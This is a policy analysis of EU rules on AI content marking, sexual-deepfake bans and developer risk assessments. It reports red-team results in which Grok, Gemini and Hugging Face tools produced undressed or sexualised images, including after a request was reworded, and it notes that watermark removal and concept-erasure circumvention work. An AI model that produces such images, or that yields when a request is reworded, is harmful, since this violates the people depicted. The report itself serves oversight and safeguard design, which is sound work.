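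Deliberate removal is a greater problem. In a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2024, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. Ordinary users would find this harder than these experts did, but a criminal could do it easily if one person turned the technique into a simple tool. The code sensibly requires signatories to assess such attacks, but it cannot make a watermark permanent.

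Metadata often fails simply because platforms don't tell viewers what it shows. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

A platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer under the AI Act, so the Commission can merely encourage it to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act may require more from the largest platforms.

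### Do labels change what people believe?

*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) reports two survey experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with different labels or none. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the content as AI-generated had little effect on how likely people were to engage with it. Some of the other labels included a warning that the content might mislead, which the EU icon does not.

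Labels appear to be less effective against persuasive arguments. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages changed people's support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average, and an AI label made no significant difference. An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so this result is not necessarily a failure of labeling.

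Deepfakes are a better test of labels because they present false evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake still let it influence how guilty they judged the person to be. A label may therefore inform viewers that a video is fake but do much less to protect the victim.

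Labels can also make people doubt true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that the label made nearly 5,000 British and American participants rate headlines as less accurate, whether or not they were true. A charity that labels an AI-made illustration of a real famine could therefore lose credibility, and a propagandist could avoid that loss by omitting the label.

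All four studies used surveys, and none tested the EU icon. People pay more attention in surveys than when scrolling on a phone, so the icon's effect in everyday use could be smaller.

### Why a good detector can still raise many false alarms

Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 5% are synthetic. Its detector finds 90% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones.

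| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Real | 9,500 | 940,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 54,500 | 945,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 54,500 flags, 9,500 are wrong, or about 17%, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of real images. The proportion rises when synthetic images are rarer. If they made up 1% of the million, the detector would flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 real images, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

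A detector that looks for a strong watermark can do much better than this. If it wrongly flagged one real image in 10,000, it would raise 95 false alarms, or 0.2% of all flags. For forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in content without a mark, wrongly flagging 1% of real images is more plausible. This difference supports the code's decision to make forensic detection optional and to let providers restrict its results to experts.

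Using many detectors also increases false alarms. If a fact-checker ran one genuine photograph through 50 detectors, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flagged it as synthetic would be nearly 40%. A signpost that identifies the right detector would avoid most of these errors.

The 90% detection rate also holds only if the tools added marks. If half of the synthetic images came from tools that don't add them, the detector would find about 22,500 synthetic images and miss more than half. About 30% of its flags would be wrong.

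### A workable minimum or a burden on honest developers?

Critics of marking argue that it costs honest companies money and barely affects dishonest ones. A small app maker has to add two kinds of mark, provide a detector and test everything, while a fraudster can use a free model on a home computer and add no mark. Only 3 of the 40 providers that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through Google and Apple were based in the EU, so enforcement will often depend on authorities reaching companies abroad.

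Labels can also harm honest users. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs after minor edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The EU's separate icon for modified content should reduce this problem, but viewers cannot tell from the icon whether a face or the sky was replaced unless the deployer adds an explanation.

Civil society groups worry about different problems. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, objected that the metadata measure in the second draft of the code did not address privacy. An activist could be in danger if a file revealed who had made it. Under the final version, providers are to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. WITNESS also wanted stronger requirements for models that anyone can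 download and for public reporting, and the final code remains weak on both.

Supporters of marking can reply that most people who share synthetic content are not skilled criminals. A person who forwards a fake picture of a flood usually believes it or has not thought about it, and has no reason to remove a watermark. If a platform detects the mark, it can tell later viewers that the picture is synthetic. Marks can also help researchers measure how much synthetic content is spreading, and help companies keep it out of their training data. Most of the largest developers started marking before they had to, which suggests that they can manage the cost, and smaller companies can often use a supplier's system.

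The supporters have the better argument as long as nobody treats a missing mark as proof that something is real. People may be more likely to make that mistake as marks become more common. The EU icon could make this worse, since people who often see labels on harmless advertisements may assume that an unlabelled video of a politician is genuine.

Two changes would make marking more useful without adding much to developers' costs. Providers could publish their detectors' error rates, including those after ordinary compression and editing, since they already have to run the tests. Large platforms could have a clear duty to preserve marks and show them to viewers, because a mark is of little use if the platform deletes it during upload.

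## How strong must safeguards against sexual deepfakes be?

Marks and labels would not have helped the women whose photographs Grok, xAI's chatbot, altered in early 2026. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X, which has Grok built in, added a button that let users edit any picture on the network with Grok without needing the poster's consent. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly underneath. Viewers could already tell that such a picture was fake because the request appeared directly above it.

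Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has required providers of image, video and audio generators to prevent the most explicit sexual deepfakes. Their safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate" and work reliably, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate. It also does not cover many of the pictures that made Grok notorious.

### What happened with Grok

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that period. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies about 3 million images overall. Chance alone would rarely shift that total by more than 30,000. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the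 sample, so the true number could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000.

The total depends far more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear without checking whether the original photographs already showed them that way or whether they had agreed to the change. *The New York Times* counted only images of women and estimated that 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised. Euronews (2026) later wrote that Grok had generated millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images, but neither estimate supports that claim.

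On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

Regulators had already begun to act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, to find out whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that in February, 61 data protection authorities from around the world reminded companies that image generators must comply with the law. The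 authorities were particularly concerned about generators built into social networks.

The Commission could use the Digital Services Act against X because Grok was part of a very large platform. That law does not cover stand-alone "nudification" apps (Tech Policy Press, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Digital Omnibus, told Euronews (2026) that "there was perceived to be a lacuna in the law" and that legislators saw the Omnibus as a chance to fill it. Parliament backed a ban by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (Heise, *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*).

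### What the two bans cover

The first ban, in Article 5(1)(ba), covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It does not cover written stories. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular creation or alteration. Someone who agreed to pose for a nude photograph has therefore not agreed to let an AI system turn it into a pornographic video.

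Recital 12 of the amending regulation defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The table applies this definition to material made without the consent of the person shown.

| Material | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A beach photograph turned into a realistic nude | Yes | It shows intimate parts |
| A cloned voice that makes a real person seem to be having sex | Yes | Realism can lie in the voice alone |
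| A topless photograph altered to show full nudity | Yes | The change increases the exposure |
| A nude photograph with a new background | No | The exposure stays the same |
| A photograph of a clothed woman, altered to show her in a bikini | Usually not | Partial nudity is allowed if it reveals no intimate parts |
| A realistic nude of a person who does not exist | No | Nobody is identifiable |

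Virtual fitting rooms remain legal if they expose no intimate parts or the customer explicitly consents. Medical uses such as simulated mammograms also need consent, unless the patient cannot give it, for instance in an emergency.

The row about bikinis describes the typical request to Grok. Some of Grok's pictures, such as those with transparent clothing or exposed buttocks, would have broken the ban, but many would not. Legislators had a reason not to ban pictures of people in swimwear, because such a rule would also affect fashion advertising and satire. The victims can still rely on data protection law.

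The second ban, in Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 directive. This includes wholly synthetic images, so the child need not be identifiable or even real, and consent is irrelevant. The first ban's exception for edits that leave the exposure unchanged does not apply here, so software that merely sharpens an existing abuse image is manipulating prohibited material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an international hotline association's explanation of the new rules, notes that generative tools can alter pictures of real children as well as create new ones.

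### When a provider or deployer breaks the bans

Article 5(1a) limits both bans. A provider breaks them by placing a system on the market or putting it into service in either of two situations:

- Producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

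The word "reproducible" presumably excludes accidents. If an image generator produces one nude in ten million ordinary requests and nobody can make it happen again, the provider has probably not broken the ban. A result is reproducible when the same kind of request consistently produces it for every user.

The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking into account foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report. A company with an excellent filter could therefore still break the ban if it ignored a victim's emails reporting a way around it.

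An AI system built to undress people without their consent is illegal however many filters it has, while one that can only compose piano music needs no safeguards because it could not produce sexual deepfakes. News reports such as Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, often shorten the rules to a requirement that AI systems have adequate safeguards, which doesn't fit either case.

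Deployers break the bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency may use a badly protected image generator to make pictures of shoes, and it is not liable if a nude appears by accident. But an employee who bypasses a lawful tool's filters to make a nude image of a colleague can put the agency in breach, if the agency is responsible for that use.

### What makes a safeguard adequate

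Recital 12 lists safeguards that a provider could use, but does not require all of them. Some are of little use once people can download the system and run it themselves.

| Safeguard | How it works | After an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | The developer removes sexual images from the training data | Stays in the model, but others can add the images back through further training |
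| Refusal training | The model learns to turn down certain requests | Stays in the model until someone trains it out |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | The software steers requests and limits what a picture can show | Works only if users keep that software |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | A program checks each request before the model sees it | Same |
| Content classification and filtering | A second model examines the uploaded photograph or the finished image | Same |
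| Usage restrictions | The provider limits who may use the system and for what | Only a licence remains |
| Abuse detection | The provider looks for suspicious patterns across many requests | Impossible, because the provider sees no requests |
| Notice and action | People report abuse and the provider responds | Can improve the next version but not existing copies |

Cleaning training data deserves more attention than it usually gets. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 known child abuse images in a public dataset that companies had used to train image models. Developers need to remove such images, but that isn't enough, because a model can still combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult nudity. Child protection groups therefore advise developers not to include images of children and images of adult nudity in the same training set.

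A safeguard must be reasonable for the specific system. To be adequate, it must also align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned material. A provider that buys the best filter on the market but never tests it meets only the first of these two conditions for adequacy. A provider whose tests show that its old filter works poorly meets neither.

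The first condition becomes stricter as the industry improves. In November 2026, OpenAI released practical resources for developers and a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). If such tools are good and easy to obtain, a small company will find it harder to argue that adequate detection is beyond its means.

The second condition conflicts slightly with the binding text. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas recital 12 also accepts those that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to contradict it. The two provisions can probably be reconciled, because no filter is perfect and requiring perfection would amount to banning image generators. A provider would still be unwise to rely on the recital if its filter stops only most requests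 for the material.

Providers also have to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that require no significant technical modification. Rewording a request requires no modification, so a filter that recognises only the word "naked" is inadequate. Retraining a model on thousands of new pictures would be a significant modification, so this duty would not cover it.

Under Recital 12, a provider that keeps control of its system, for example by running it on a website, is expected to do more. It might have to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. Neither the recital nor the article sets a deadline for correcting a fault. Grok would have produced millions of images during an eleven-day delay.

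### How can a company test for illegal images?

A provider that has to demonstrate its safeguards needs to try to defeat them, which is called red-teaming. This is fairly simple for material showing adults, because testers can use photographs of employees who have explicitly consented or pictures of people who do not exist.

Testing for child abuse material is much harder because a successful test would create an image that is illegal to make or possess in most circumstances. Under recital 13, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming or evaluation that checks whether a system complies. But this applies only where national law recognises what the 2011 directive calls a "without right" defence, for people entitled to do what would otherwise be a crime. The defence can also cover police who need such material for an investigation.

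The recital does not itself give testers that defence. A company with safety teams in Dublin and Warsaw would have to check Irish and Polish criminal law, and might find that only one allows the test. In November 2025, the British government proposed a clearer arrangement, under which it would authorise AI companies and child protection organisations to test models for this purpose.

Without such permission, companies can test the two elements separately, by measuring how often a model produces sexual images of adults and how well its filters recognise children. They can then refuse to release a model that does badly on either test. These tests provide weaker evidence than a direct test would, but they do not create the material the ban is meant to prevent.

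### How well do the safeguards work?

The best evidence comes from comparing products. In January 2026, after X had announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexualised versions. They often told it that the person shown had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round about two weeks later. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or very similar requests.

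These numbers are small, and the reporters asked for sexualised pictures, many of which would be outside the ban. But since three competitors could refuse, xAI could hardly have claimed that the state of the art did not allow it to do the same.

By the autumn, Grok seems to have become stricter about nudity. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a test that *The Guardian* published on 1 October. A reporter gave several chatbots a picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request, but both refused to remove a woman's dress. Grok then offered a "less explicit version", which might have shown her in underwear. Google's Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, but did so after the reporter reworded the request.

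The woman in the hijab was AI-generated, and a handful of requests cannot show how often a filter fails. But the test does show that companies protect roughly the same parts of the body as the ban does, so neither protects a Muslim woman whose hair appears uncovered in a fake picture. The change in Gemini's answer also shows why a provider needs to test many versions of a request.

Tools on open platforms do much worse. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine of the most popular image tools on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The same article reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must refer to a larger group than the nine.

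These tests suggest that whether a company uses safeguards matters more than which ones it chooses. They do not isolate the effect of any single measure, because the companies behind the large chatbots use several at once and also have more money and more to lose. Research on the models themselves is less encouraging. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Minh Pham and colleagues found that none of the techniques they tested for making a trained model forget a subject, such as nudity, removed it completely.

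### A dedicated nudification app

An app advertised for undressing women is the easiest case. Its intended purpose is to make banned material, so the quality of its filters is irrelevant. A tick box saying "I have permission" would not change this if the advertisements invite users to upload pictures of classmates.

The provider might respond by renaming the app a "clothes changer" and deleting the advertisements. An authority could still use the instructions and other documents to show what the app is for. If that failed, it could rely on the second situation in Article 5(1a), because an app that undresses anyone on request makes the result foreseeable and reproducible.

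A company can lawfully sell a system for making sexual images of real people who consent, such as adult performers. Under Recital 12, the company should distribute the system in a way that lets it reliably collect and prove their consent. A tick box would not reliably prove consent, because the person who ticks it is usually not the person in the photograph. The company could instead ask performers to confirm their identity on camera and approve each project.

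Apps of this kind have been easy to find. In October 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could reach 135 "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Together, the apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals almost certainly include popular photo and video editors that can also undress people in images. By comparison, the publication Indicator estimated in July 2025 that 85 dedicated nudification websites earned at most $36 million a year. Many of the 135 apps therefore probably fall under the safeguards test, because undressing people is not their stated purpose.

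The investigators also found that apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google removed them from the stores. Removal stops new downloads, but existing users lose access only when the provider changes the app or shuts down its servers.

Article 5 prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but does not mention app stores, so the Commission is using the Digital Services Act to approach them. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that on the day the bans began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps were available or spreading on their services and what they had done about it. Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants to know how the platforms assess the risk of fuelling violence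 against women and how they stop minors from downloading illegal apps.

### A general image editor with filters

The photo app that lets people upload a picture and type the change they want is a harder case. Its maker didn't design it to undress people, but some users will try to use it that way, so the maker needs adequate safeguards.

Suppose the maker tests the app with 2,000 requests for banned images, using photographs of consenting volunteers. One filter checks the requests and blocks 1,800. A second filter checks the images generated from the other 200 and blocks 190. Ten images get through, a failure rate of 0.5%.

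At that rate, 100,000 such requests a month would produce about 500 images. A user who tried 100 times would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If the app suspended accounts after three blocked requests, the chance would fall to 1.5%. A simple usage restriction can therefore achieve more than a slightly better filter, although users could get around a suspension by opening another account.

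These calculations assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. But someone who finds a request that works can repeat it and share it with others. The app's maker would need to notice this within hours, block the request and test similar ones, so the duty to correct misuse matters as much as the initial failure rate.

As with the cyberattack tests, a small test with no failures proves little. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the maker would need to run about 3,000 requests without a failure. A small company can probably afford this, because software can send the requests and do most of the checking.

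Stricter filters also block more legitimate pictures. If users request 5 million ordinary edits a month and the app's filters wrongly block 0.2% of them, 10,000 edits are lost each month. These might include pictures of breastfeeding or of scars after breast surgery. The app cannot tell whether a stranger in a photograph has consented to a nude version, so the safest policy for its maker is to refuse all realistic nudity, including what the ban allows.

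### An openly released model

The bans apply to AI systems, and a file of model weights without an interface is generally not a system. A developer who publishes only the weights of an image model may therefore be outside the bans, while a company that publishes the same model with ready-to-use software is within them. Legislators clearly expected the bans to cover at least some open-source releases, because they mention such releases in recital 12 when explaining which corrective measures are reasonable. A person who uploads a tool as a hobby may also be outside the bans, because placing a system on the market requires commercial activity.

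The AI Forensics test points to a serious problem for the tools that the bans do cover. A tool that undresses someone in response to a plain request needs no technical modification to do so, and if it also has no moderation, its provider has almost no defence.

Judging a developer is harder when it included safeguards that other people then removed. The answer depends on whether removing them requires "significant technical modification". If users can turn off the filter in the settings, the developer should have foreseen that they would. If they have to retrain the model with their own data and equipment, the modification is probably significant. But one skilled person can do the retraining and publish the result, and thousands of others can then download the modified model without doing any technical work themselves.

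The sensible reading is that anyone who publishes the altered version commercially becomes responsible for it. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written on behalf of the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, recommended this. But there are many such publishers, and they are often anonymous. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants for identifiable people depicted women.

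Developers of open models can fairly argue that the law should not require what they cannot do, since they lose control of their models after release. Researchers and small European companies also rely on models they can study and change. Recital 12 partly addresses these concerns by making the duty to correct misuse depend on how the provider distributes its system. But the argument has less force before release, when the developer still controls the model. It can clean the training data and test how easily others can remove the safeguards. If they are too easy to remove, it can offer the model only through a website. A developer's choice to release a model in a way that makes later correction impossible is a reason to require more prevention beforehand.

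### Is the ban too broad?

Supporters of the ban start from victims' experience. Kitson quotes McNamara as saying that victims used to have to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that "now we are stopping it at source". A court order cannot make classmates forget a picture, and any copy a victim has removed may reappear elsewhere. Sexual deepfakes also harm public life, because women who expect to be targeted may decide not to stand for election. Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page from a group in the European Parliament, cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, of whom 138 were women.

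AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but opposed making providers liable for every conceivable use of their products. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued in April 2026 that no company can guarantee its safeguards will never fail, and that systems that take considerable effort to misuse should stay legal. The final text largely follows this advice, but it does not adopt their proposal to make editing apps obtain consent from every real person shown, with exceptions for art and satire. That rule would cover edits involving swimwear and hijabs, but it would also require someone brightening a wedding photograph to get consent from every guest shown.

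EDRi and its partners, including AlgorithmWatch, were more critical of the final text. They accept that the harm is severe but fear the ban will lead companies to remove lawful material, including consensual adult content, sex workers' pictures and information about sexual health. They also object to liability that arises merely because someone can misuse a general-purpose system.

The wording resolves the second objection, since a provider with adequate safeguards is not liable, but it only partly resolves the first. Consensual material remains legal, but a provider can be fined up to 7% of its turnover for allowing too much and faces no penalty under the AI Act for blocking too much. The photo app's maker will therefore lean towards blocking material, even if the recitals allow it.

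EDRi also criticises how legislators passed the ban. Under Article 112, the Commission reviews the list of prohibited practices every year and can propose additions. Legislators instead added the ban to a law on simplification, a process EDRi considers rushed and lacking in public consultation, particularly with the people affected. This criticism is fair, and a normal review might have clarified questions such as the status of model weights. But a separate law would probably have taken much longer, leaving apps like those in the October investigation legal under the AI Act in the meantime.

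EDRi also complains that European companies may still develop and export systems that are illegal in the EU. Recital 12 confirms that the ban does not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to make such images. This is reasonable for research and for general image models, which need to represent human anatomy. It is much harder to defend for an app whose only purpose is to undress people, because women outside the EU suffer the same harm as women inside it.

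### What the Commission's guidelines need to settle

The most practical criticism is that providers cannot tell how good their safeguards must be. "Reasonable" and "adequate" are familiar terms in law, and a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date. But courts usually apply such terms after an accident to decide who pays. In the AI Act, they determine whether a company may sell its product, and violations carry the Act's highest penalties.

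On 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply, the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines, and it will accept comments until 8 January 2027. According to Techkoll, the draft adds to the existing guidelines on prohibited practices and covers both bans. A final version published before December would have been far more useful to companies trying to comply.

The Commission could require each provider to record how many requests it tested, how many got past the safeguards and how its results compare with those of similar products. An authority could then see that a filter with a 5% failure rate is inadequate if most competitors achieve 0.5%. The guidelines do not need to set one failure rate for every product, because a website with ten million users and a program for medical students pose very different risks.

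The Commission should also say whether installing someone else's altered version of a model counts as a significant modification, since the liability of many open developers depends on it. It should set a deadline for providers that run their own servers to correct reported faults, preferably within hours if a method of exploiting the fault is already spreading. Finally, it should confirm that providers need not block lawful nudity, and accept reliable proof of consent as an alternative to a blanket refusal.

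## How well have developers assessed their own risks?

Nobody outside the companies knows how accurate developers' risk assessments are, because most published ones are too vague to check. This makes it hard for authorities to decide whether to trust a company's test results, including those on sexual deepfakes. In the few public cases where outsiders tested a model that its developer had also tested, they sometimes agreed with the developer and sometimes found a danger it had missed.

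No available study directly measures compliance with the general-purpose code. Researchers rely on public documents, while signatories send fuller ones to the AI Office. Most of the evidence also predates the start of enforcement in August 2026.

### What companies promise

In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (April 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft of the code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, which weakens the complaint that the code invented duties nobody could meet. But they were looking for precedents and explicitly did not judge compliance, so a passage could count as relevant whether it stated a firm commitment or a vague intention.

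A stricter study in December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

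| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

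These scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that in practice. Stelling and colleagues also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. That explanation is more convincing for risk analysis, where even the combined best practices reach only 39%, than for governance, where steps such as appointing a risk officer require no new science.

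### How the promises change

It is hard to hold a company to a framework that it can quietly rewrite. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of frameworks from seven companies. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

The four xAI revisions came with no account at all. The other eight contained 392 material changes:

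| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general subject, or the change without its direction | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about it | 118 | 30% |

Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It later removed the number and the dates, but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

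Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, the share falls to about 48%. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because losing one promise to pause development could matter more than gaining ten promises to write reports.

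The companies also failed to announce 70% of the weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, because the staff who write about the changes may be more eager to describe what is new.

The study's main weakness is that no second person coded the documents independently. Language models did much of the coding under rules that Zhu wrote, and Zhu settled the disagreements. When two other models recoded a sample, the share of changes without a clear announcement came out at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern probably isn't just a result of how the coding was done.

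The code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed, but a general description might meet this requirement. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show every edit. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which it failed to announce 58 of 86 changes clearly.

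### What the ratings measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is one of two well-known ratings that look beyond frameworks. It scored 13 companies on whether they had published 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Much of that fall may come from harder questions, because 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine were unchanged. The mix of companies also changed.

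The answers on testing are more useful than the average:

- 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do.
- Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.
- Four published the results of risk tests when they released the model.
- Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.
- One, IBM, gave enough detail for others to repeat its risk tests.

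IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company can be completely open about a dangerous product, so IBM's models are not necessarily the safest. The scores also depend on effort, as the average rose by almost 10 points after companies saw their draft results and supplied corrections or further information. Signatories of the code scored slightly higher than other companies, but Wan and colleagues believe the code came too late to have caused this. Perhaps companies that already published more were more willing to sign.

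The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more subjective. Seven experts used evidence available by 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, and the best overall grade was a C+.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for risk assessment | Signed the general-purpose code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
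| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes |

Mistral had signed the whole code but came last, partly because it had published no safety framework. The experts could not tell whether Mistral had broken a promise, had sent a framework only to the AI Office, or did not need one yet because it had no model with systemic risk.

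They found that no company had run human uplift trials on the models they rated. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Of the eight companies that the institute also rated in December 2025, four received a lower overall grade in 2026 and only Meta received a higher one. Small changes in the overall grades mean little, though, because the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators. In the *Fortune* article *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their very low grades on existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI, and all three still had an F in 2026.

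The grades also depend on things other than safety practice, such as whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be controlled. A company could assess its models carefully and still disagree with that statement. The institute acknowledges a more basic limitation, that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

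Less is known about small developers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, where many of them share models, and found few explicit references to the Act. Developers who did mention it mostly wrote about who was responsible, sometimes passing the responsibility to users, rather than about how they complied. The Act does not require anyone to mention it on Hugging Face, so omitting it is weak evidence of a breach.

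### Can readers check the test results?

To judge a company's claim that a model is safe, a reader needs to know how the company tested it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological risks. For instance, it warns against reporting only results from tests run with the safeguards switched on.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

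Such gaps can hide a worrying result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. On one test the comparison favoured the model, because the experts had taken a harder version.

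The three reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time, so they don't represent the whole industry then or best practice now. The code has since filled one of the gaps for the AI Office by requiring developers to give it random samples from each relevant evaluation, but the public still has no right to see them.

### When outsiders tested the same model

The o3 report also includes results from both OpenAI and an outside research group, SecureBio, on two versions of SecureBio's practical virology test. OpenAI used a version in which each question had one correct answer. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested no progress in a dangerous skill. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to pick out all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

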